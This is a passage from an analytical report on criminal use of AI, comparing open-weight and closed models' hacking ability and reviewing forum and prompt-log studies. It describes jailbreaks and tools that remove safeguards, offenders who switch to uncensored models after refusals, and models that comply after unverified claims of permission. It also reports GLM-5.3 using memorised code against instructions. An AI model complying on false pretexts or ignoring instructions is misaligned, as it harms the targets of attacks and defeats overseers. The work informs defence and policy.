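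Removing a model's restrictions probably does little to reduce its ability, but there is no sign that it adds any. A model can comply with a harmful request and still fail at the task. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Stokel-Walker describes, the model without its restrictions complied with every harmful request in one test, while in another it produced working exploits for known browser flaws in only 12% of attempts.

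An uncensored model's abilities therefore still depend mostly on the original model it was made from. Many of those originals are small, but the altered models Stokel-Walker found in late 2026 included versions of much more capable ones, such as GLM-5.3 and recent DeepSeek models.

### Legitimate uses and easy access

Security professionals have good reason to want a model that will write attack code, because they need to find weaknesses before criminals do. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards also help catch offenders. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police might use them to simulate attacks. Novelists may want violent or sexual scenes that an ordinary chatbot won't write.

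Other users object that mainstream models refuse too much. NPR notes complaints about refusals of innocuous requests, and some of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* were for questions about medicine and anatomy. The developer of the tool that automates removal told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful alone would "lock in power structures forever". He also maintains that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language report on Stokel-Walker's article. Nobody has measured this, and the uploaders' descriptions suggest that more of the demand is for entertainment than for research.

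The case against easy hosting is mostly that it helps people with little skill. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but sees that as different from giving everyone the finished product. Schwartz says removing safeguards once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse imagery with AI.

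For language models, the best evidence that convenience matters is the timing of new software. 10a Labs found that the number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the surge in new uncensored models and coincided with improvements in a service that lets people install a model with one command, so convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available. But the people writing these applications could program, so the trend is only indirect evidence about unskilled offenders.

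Direct evidence about criminal use of uncensored models is anecdotal. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool that removes them. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. It is not known whether either user got useful answers.

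## How far do downloadable models trail the best closed models at hacking?

An uncensored model is roughly as capable as the open-weight model it is built on, so its usefulness to an intruder depends on how good the leading open-weight models are. Most estimates from 2026 put those models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had narrowed by mid-year, but closed models have since made another large jump.

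### How researchers calculate a lag

To measure the gap, researchers give the same test to an open-weight model and a series of closed models. They then count the months between the open model's release and the release of the closed model that did about as well. For example, Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If it matches Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, it is four months behind.

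A four-month lag can mean a slight disadvantage or a huge one, depending on how fast closed models are improving. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only two months before the open-weight GLM-5.2 came out. But in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test called ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches in building an exploit, from triggering the flaw to running code of the attacker's choice.

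The gap also depends on whether it is measured from a closed model's announcement or from its public release. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so most criminals could not have used it in April. If an open-weight model matched it, the lag behind publicly available closed models would be shorter than the lag behind Anthropic's announcement.

### The UK institute's estimate

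The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks.

AISI sorted the short tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen needed a technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity, 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten. The tasks included finding and exploiting software flaws, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each model had five attempts at each task.

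GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. The result held at all four levels, although the expert level had only eight tasks, too few to say much about it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The main network test, The Last Ones, is closer to a real intrusion. It has 32 steps through a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and must plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

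On this test, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore trails the best closed models here by more than the four to seven months given in AISI's summary. That range describes GLM-5.2.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task.

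The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A cheap run that gets stuck early is of little use to an attacker, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

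These figures use the prices developers advertise for their own hosted services. AISI did not estimate what it would cost an offender to run the models on private hardware.

### Other estimates

CAISI also put GLM-5.2 four months behind, using a different method. It combined results from several tests into one score for each model using item response theory, a statistical technique that accounts for how hard each task is. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the task about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6 but below GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were both already available to the public.

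Some private testers found a smaller gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep put GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models. A study described in Jack Clark's newsletter (reproduced by 4o4-ai) measured the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human experts, and found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind.

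The newest estimate puts GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the estimate that October in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings.

| Who made the estimate | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
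| 4o4-ai (Clark's newsletter) | GLM-5 | Time that tasks take human experts | 5.7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | More than 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined score from several tests | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of about fifteen tests | 6 to 7 months |

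Epoch AI's figure is at the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations tested different models in different ways, so this does not show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October. Epoch AI built its index from about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, a skill in which closed models improved abruptly in 2026. Epoch AI found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were both far above the earlier trend.

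Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than at most other things. Across all subjects, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months for general ability, based on other organisations' data.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two open-weight models followed GLM-5.2 within about two months, with very different results. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the first, Kimi K3, as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. TechInformed reports that the British and American institutes tested it together and that Moonshot later published the weights.

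UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the last and most dangerous stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws on average.

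Kimi K3 did better on the 32-step network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives AISI's results from April, when Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was therefore close to Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, which puts it about five months behind. In exploit building, it was far behind the closed models of April.

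The joint assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

GLM-5.3 came a month later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, another test of how well models work with software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score.

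Those were the developer's own figures, but GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview in a competitor's tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the numbers behind the comparison, which come from the browser tests mentioned earlier. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12%), against 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference of six could be due to chance. Both models failed in most of their attempts, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

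Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells closed models, and evidence that a free competitor is dangerous supports its policy of restricting access to its own. But it was also admitting that anyone could now download a model close to Mythos Preview, which it had thought too risky for general release. Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's newest model by then, so the comparison does not show that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of September.

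Other evidence mostly supports the finding that GLM-5.3 was a big advance. Z.ai claims an ExploitBench score for it close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

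Epoch AI also tried GLM-5.3 on real software. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim.

Epoch's estimated lag of six to seven months is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison, because Mythos Preview was only four to five months older than GLM-5.3. Anthropic's figures cover one kind of flaw, while Epoch's index averages over many tests, so GLM-5.3 may be better at browser exploits than at hacking in general.

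Kimi K3's weaker result makes it hard to fit a single trend to these models. In early August, its result would have suggested that no open-weight model could build a complete browser exploit. By the end of the month, an open-weight model could do so about as often as Mythos Preview. The change came from one company's decision to train a model for this kind of work. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from later training. If so, a developer can close much of the gap in about two months without building a new model from scratch. The lag at any moment then depends on what the leading open-weight developers choose to train for, as well as on general progress in AI.

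### Missing defenders and memorised answers

Completing The Last Ones does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. The simulated network has no security staff or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also deliberately built a route through the network and gave the model its initial access. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access. These conditions help open and closed models alike, so they probably distort the measured lag between them less than they distort estimates of what either could do to a real target.

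Memorisation is another problem, because much of the software in these tests is public and models have often seen it in training. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open-source programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the added flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not help it find an unknown flaw in new software.

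Using memorised code was not against the rules in those runs. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memorised code, so it is unclear whether this reliance makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

Old tests also become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, the model may have memorised answers to the original test, or both. Either way, a high score on the original test is weaker evidence than it appears of how well a model would handle a flaw that is new to everyone.

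The tests may make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it did not tune its set-up for each one. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as released, not versions with the trained refusals removed. Removing them would probably have made little difference to the exploit tests, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse those, but a criminal who retrained the model on hacking tasks might get more out of it.

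### Which models refuse

AISI and CAISI usually switch off a closed model's outer safeguards for capability tests, because they want to know the most the model can do. This removes most of the model's protection against misuse, but the public gets the model with the safeguards on. An offender therefore has to choose between an open-weight model that rarely refuses and a stronger closed model that may refuse much of the job.

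The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety organisation, set it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Anyone asking for openly offensive work would therefore have got more help from GLM-5.2, even though SaferAI rated it a few months behind in ability.

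GLM-5.2 is trained to refuse some requests. It refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. Its refusals therefore seem to depend mainly on whether a request is obviously criminal. They offer little protection against exploit building, because a criminal could request the same technical task as a professional testing a client's defences.

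Safeguards did little to limit the other open-weight models either. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but the refusals hardly affected the results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint British and American tests, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

Z.ai promised several layers of protection for GLM-5.3, which Baptista and Chen list as filters for dangerous requests, monitoring of the model's activity and training to refuse malicious work. Only the training still applies when somebody runs the model on private hardware.

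Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while none succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own defences alongside a competitor's, so this is weaker evidence about Claude than an outside test would be. SaferAI's difficulty in testing Opus 4.7 gives the Claude result some independent support.

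Not all closed models are so well protected. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in jailbreak tests on hacking, though its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The Next Web reports that the research organisation Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.ai, whose models people have already downloaded, these companies can at least fix weaknesses once they are found.

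### The closed frontier in December 2026

Closed models had moved well beyond the 32-step network by the end of 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers planned it around likely threats and put the design through a security review. They did not plant a route for an attacker, so a model had to find its own way in.

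GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts, and a technical fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

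Zero Energy shares some of the older network's limits. No security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public could not expect the same help from either one. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already been far above the earlier trend in Epoch's index, so the test still shows how quickly the best closed models improved.

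AISI's report covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't directly measure how open-weight models would do. Irregular's 13 scenarios, which require a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages, allow a rough comparison. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Its average success rate was therefore at most 23%, the figure it would have reached by completing those three every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports averages of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on the same scenarios.

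GLM-5.3 therefore trailed a closed model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and would probably have failed too. No open-weight model has matched GPT-6 Astra yet, so nobody can say how many months behind it they are.

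## Which AI tools do offenders choose?

The offenders whose AI use researchers can observe mostly choose mainstream hosted models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many forum users are curious about criminal AI services, but few report success with them. Offenders appear to use uncensored models mainly as a fallback when a hosted model refuses a request. This evidence may understate the use of downloaded models, because private use leaves few traces.

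### Talk on criminal forums

The broadest evidence comes from the forum study by Hughes and colleagues. They searched an archive of posts for 13 terms, ranging from product names to everyday words such as "model" and "prompt", and included the whole thread if any post matched. After they dropped threads that began before ChatGPT's release month, November 2022, 97,895 remained, the last from December 2025. Some of these threads hardly concern AI.

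The team could not read every thread, so it used a program to group threads with similar wording into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. The program missed a good deal, and on one site's AI boards it failed to place 44% of the threads in any topic. The researchers therefore also read threads closely. They drew 300 at random from across the forums and years, and another 300 from across the topics. An open-weight model running on their own machines picked out 2,603 more as discussions of "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from a description in ordinary language. Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

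The samples gave different impressions of how people on the forums use AI. The open-weight model picked long, detailed and mostly relevant examples, but Hughes and colleagues warn that these alone would have been wholly misleading, because they made AI coding look far more common than it was. People in the data mainly used AI for small frauds and get-rich-quick schemes, such as filling websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money. Judging criminal use from striking examples of AI hacking risks the same mistake.

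Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal AI services on most of the major forums. Other users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted examples of chatbots discussing crime. They hardly ever described getting useful work out of one, and many reviews were poor. The researchers' count of threads mentioning WormGPT never reached 25. The apparent developers of one service that had closed told forum users that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They added that anyone could get equally good results from a jailbreak or from the open-weight model they had used.

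Talk about these services has declined since early 2024, and discussion of how to jailbreak mainstream models has largely replaced it. Of six mainstream products tracked by name, ChatGPT appeared in the most threads on average. Mentions of Claude grew steadily and then jumped in early 2026.

Jailbreaking hosted models got harder from late 2024, with users complaining that methods were difficult to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many considered DeepSeek's models less strict than American ones. Others began sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models they ran on their own computers, where a method that works once keeps working because no provider updates the model. But these models were slower and generally much less useful, and they needed a lot of hardware.

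These users evidently valued a model that would reliably comply, but were dissatisfied with the quality of its answers. Many of their complaints predate GLM-5.2 and the other strong open-weight models of mid-2026, so they may no longer apply to anyone who can afford to run those models.

A smaller study of 160 forum threads, by Benoît Dupont, Chad Whelan and Serge-Olivier Paquette, found a similar preference for mainstream tools. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary, it found many attempts to jailbreak or adopt mainstream products and very little successful use of purpose-built criminal ones. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that people in those threads often doubted AI-written code for complex attacks and complained of errors and invented functions.

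A large number of posts about AI on criminal forums doesn't show that criminals rely on it, because much of the talk that Hughes and colleagues read was speculation, news and requests for free access. DIGIT reports that the security company Group-IB, which describes AI as core infrastructure for criminals, found 23,621 opening posts and 298,231 replies about AI on criminal forums in 2025. There were slightly fewer replies than in 2023, when Group-IB counted more than 300,000.

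### The move to Claude in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of these for signs of change. The main change was that people on the forums began using Claude for coding in large numbers from January, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, legal or not, and few used it for code specific to cybercrime.

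The evidence for 2026 is weaker than the evidence for earlier years. Of the 575 threads, 548 came from the AI classifier, which was already known to favour discussions of coding. The threads are good evidence that forum users who write software took up Claude, but they can't show what share of all criminal AI use this was.

The popularity of Claude for generic work also helps explain why criminal AI services lost their audience. A model that never refuses is an advantage only for the part of the work that looks criminal. A mainstream model will help with a website or a database without a jailbreak, and will usually do it better than an unrestricted one.

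### What offenders' own logs contain

The logs that Cisco Talos studied are a more direct record of offenders' AI use than forum posts, which show what people choose to tell strangers. Coding assistants save a user's requests on the user's computer, and some offenders had accidentally exposed these files online. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Talos found in them.

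Some people used AI to write malicious software. Others used it to expand existing criminal operations, for example with a system for sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. A third group looked for flaws in other people's software, often saying they wanted to earn a "bug bounty", a reward that a company pays to outsiders who report weaknesses. At least one of them was apparently telling the truth, since his files listed the systems he had permission to test and he had prepared more than 40 reports. In other cases, Talos could not tell whether the user had a real client or had invented one to get the model to comply.

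The reliance on closed models that Axios reported partly reflects where Talos looked. The assistants that left the logs normally run on hosted models, so their logs will contain mostly hosted models, whatever other offenders prefer. A year earlier, Talos's July 2025 announcement, carried by Zawya, began with the growing use of uncensored, jailbroken and purpose-built criminal models. The two publications drew on different material, so they don't show that offenders moved from one kind of tool to the other.

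One set of files does show an offender changing tools. A Spanish speaker had built an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a series of actions by itself, and given it a name, a memory and standing instructions. He wanted it to find weaknesses in small apps inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. The model refused. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent then copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

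An uncensored model let this offender finish a job that would otherwise have stalled. Switching to it was probably easy, because he could keep the agent's instructions, which were in ordinary files outside the model. A weaker model may have been good enough, because several of the flaws were basic mistakes in the apps' design.

### Who benefits most

People on the forums who could already program got the most from AI. They said it saved them time by replacing searches for error messages and copying code from reference sites. They also said that using it well requires knowing what to ask for and being able to spot mistakes. Beginners were still complaining in 2026, after Claude had become popular. Some people finished a project with AI and announced it on a forum, but then could not make money from it.

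Hughes and colleagues also doubt that uncensored chatbots will become an important way to learn hacking. Newcomers join these forums for community as well as knowledge, and many dislike the idea of getting either from a machine.

Biasini reports a similar gap between novices and experts. Novices could produce working malicious tools but could not improve or maintain them. Experts got much more out of the models and built what Talos calls "astonishing capabilities". In one set of 64 sessions, a fairly junior security tester had the AI build and run a password-guessing tool. The surviving log records about 1.9 million guesses and no successful login.

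The man behind the bulk email system knew a great deal about how email providers treat mass mailings but little about programming, and he left nearly all the building to the AI. The system was far bigger than he could have written alone, but it was full of faults. A basic form of email authentication failed throughout the recorded period, and the AI spent much of the conversation repairing problems it had caused. AI made up for his weakness in programming, but the plan depended on his own knowledge of email. An offender with experience of one part of a crime may therefore gain more than a complete beginner or someone who can already do every part.

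Some beginners do cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes another case from the Talos logs, in which an inexperienced user built software to flood websites with traffic and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

Anthropic has published evidence that seems to contradict the link between skill and benefit. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for roughly 8% of the variation there (0.28 squared).

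But the score measures how much a case should worry defenders, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An unskilled user who asks for help inside somebody else's network can score highly and still fail. The forum users and Talos, by contrast, were judging whether the results were any good.

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. But Anthropic writes in the report that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A few people with little training may now achieve remarkable things while most beginners on the forums still struggle. The forum study is better evidence about the typical beginner than Anthropic's cases are, since those cases tell us more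 about the most dangerous exceptions.

### Resold and stolen accounts

Since offenders want mainstream models, they also want accounts for them. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot platforms. Many buyers had reached the limits of their own subscriptions and wanted cheap premium access, while others wanted help to return after a ban. People on these forums had long offered such services for social media. Forum users began discussing the resale of credit for OpenAI's models within months of ChatGPT's release.

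Some offenders steal access to AI models instead of buying it. Talos found signs that people were using companies' compromised AI accounts or stolen tokens, strings of characters that let a program use a paid account. In one case, a Chinese-speaking user had his AI assistant look for ways to exceed his quota on hosted models.

A resold account may cost less than a subscription, and it links the buyer's requests to someone else's name. The model's safeguards still apply, and the provider can still close the account. Buyers apparently care more about the model's ability than about avoiding refusals. This fits the earlier finding by Sophos that sellers advertise access to well-known chatbots using the chatbots' real names.

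Buyers can't be sure of getting what they pay for. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams from January 2026, mostly by sellers who offered Claude access or upgrades that did not exist. There are therefore fewer working accounts for sale than advertisements suggest, as is also the case for criminal AI services.

### Do safeguards deter offenders?

The two main studies reach opposite conclusions about safeguards. Hughes and colleagues call them useful and effective because they add time, cost and trouble. They think this has helped to keep beginners from using AI for crime on a large scale, even though a determined person can get round the safeguards. Biasini reports that safeguards gave little protection on any platform.

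The argument that safeguards hinder offenders rests largely on what forum users said. Jailbreaks became scarce and short-lived after 2024, and those shared in 2026 were increasingly elaborate. Hughes and colleagues also cite a seller who was charging $1 for a fake nude picture of a real woman in 2023. They reason that such a business exists partly because ordinary tools would not make the pictures, and they suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. The demand for help after bans also suggests that account closures cause offenders trouble, but none of this evidence shows how many people gave up.

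Biasini bases his case on how AI models responded to offenders' requests. Talos found no sophisticated tricks in the logs, and in most cases an unverified claim to have permission was enough. When the email operator asked whether his plan was legal, the AI at first called it close to phishing. After he made one false claim about where the addresses came from, the AI withdrew its objection and invented a further justification. The model that helped build the traffic-flooding software objected only after it had supplied the basic tool. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for "a little bit more protection", though he accepted that models must also serve people who look for software flaws for a living.

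Timing does not explain the disagreement well. The forum data run to July 2026, and Talos published in August, using at least some material from that year. If safeguards had collapsed in 2026, forum users should have stopped complaining about them, but they were still looking for ways to get round the safeguards.

The forum posts and the logs differ more in the people they capture. People whose requests a model has refused have a reason to ask for help on a forum, while people with a working method have a reason to keep quiet, since publicity may lead the provider to block it. Forum posts will therefore tend to make safeguards look stronger than they are. The logs make safeguards look weaker than they are, because a person who gives up after two refusals leaves a short file that few researchers would notice, whereas a person whose model cooperates may leave thousands of recorded actions.

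Skill also explains part of the conflict. Biasini reports that users who seemed to be novices often received demands for proof of permission from the models, and one received a warning that testing a company's systems without authorisation was illegal. Skilled users tended to meet less resistance, perhaps because their requests read like ordinary professional work. But the email operator and the owner of the hijacked televisions were not skilled programmers, and safeguards did not stop them.

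Talos also counted as a weakness of safeguards some cooperation that may have been appropriate. Developers intend their models to help genuine bug hunters, and the logs included at least one apparently genuine bug hunter and several doubtful cases. Models were inconsistent even with the same user. The junior tester's assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and declined to make a form for stealing passwords, but at other times it started an attack on a login page after a few words from him.

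Most of the remaining disagreement comes from what each team counts as success, so both can be right. The Spanish-speaking offender lost a lot of time to a model that refused him, then completed the attack with another model. By Biasini's standard the safeguard failed, because the attack went ahead. Hughes and colleagues consider what happens when thousands of people face the same delay, and some of them will give up.

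The evidence fits the view that safeguards slow many beginners down but stop few people who persist. Uncensored models limit how much safeguards can hinder offenders, who can switch models when getting around the safeguards becomes more trouble than switching. When the only alternatives were slow and inaccurate, switching meant accepting much worse results. As free alternatives improve, offenders give up less by switching, so the difficulties that forum users reported in 2024 and 2025 may not last.

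### What nobody can count

Each of the main sources on tool choice leaves out a different group of people.

| Evidence | Whom it covers | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forum threads (Hughes and colleagues) | People who discuss crime on forums that anyone can join | Closed groups, and people who keep a working method to themselves |
| Prompt logs (Biasini) | Users of coding assistants who exposed their files by mistake | Careful offenders, people who gave up early, and users of other software |
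| Banned accounts (Guru and colleagues) | Claude users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail | Claude users it did not catch, and everyone who used another model |

Hughes and colleagues accept that successful offenders may say nothing in public, but argue that a real breakthrough would still have visible effects on the forums, such as guides, tools and services for sale, because earlier innovations did. This argument is reasonable for methods that thousands of people use, but weaker for a small professional group, which would gain nothing by selling its methods to competitors.

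Unlike forum researchers, AI providers can read what a user asked for, follow the work over weeks and confirm that a model was used. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds suspicious activity through automated detection, its own staff, outside partners and public information, and bans the accounts involved. The resulting reports are strong evidence that a particular kind of misuse happens, and they show which tasks offenders want help with. Of the 832 accounts, for example, 69% sought help with developing malware or other attack tools, but only 6.5% used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network.

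We can't tell from these reports which tools offenders prefer. Anthropic's data cover only Claude accounts, because Anthropic can't see how people use anyone else's models. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, but they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. This may have raised the figure, because a coding assistant that carries out hundreds of actions leaves more detail than a short chat. Resale also makes it hard to count offenders by account, since several people may share one account and one person may go through many.

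Trends within a single provider's data are also uncertain. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that offenders are moving to riskier activities, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic also tries to measure uplift in its case studies, but has to estimate what an offender would have done without AI.

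The offenders described in Anthropic's September report had used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more powerful Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, in which somebody was trying to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Offenders may have found the cheaper models good enough, or they may have been unable to access the stronger ones or get past their safeguards.

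No company holds even this partial record when people run open-weight models on private hardware. The public model pages that Lin and colleagues studied do not record such use, and companies that rent out computing power may not know what their customers run. Researchers usually learn of it only when an offender talks about it or exposes his files, or when police seize his computer.

When an offender switches models, the first provider can easily think it stopped the attack. The company whose model refused the Spanish-speaking offender may have seen only blocked requests and then no more activity, while the offender carried out the rest of the attack on a model the company could not see. Nobody knows how many other offenders have made the same switch, so nobody can reliably estimate what share use uncensored models.

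## How much does AI help people write malware and break into systems?

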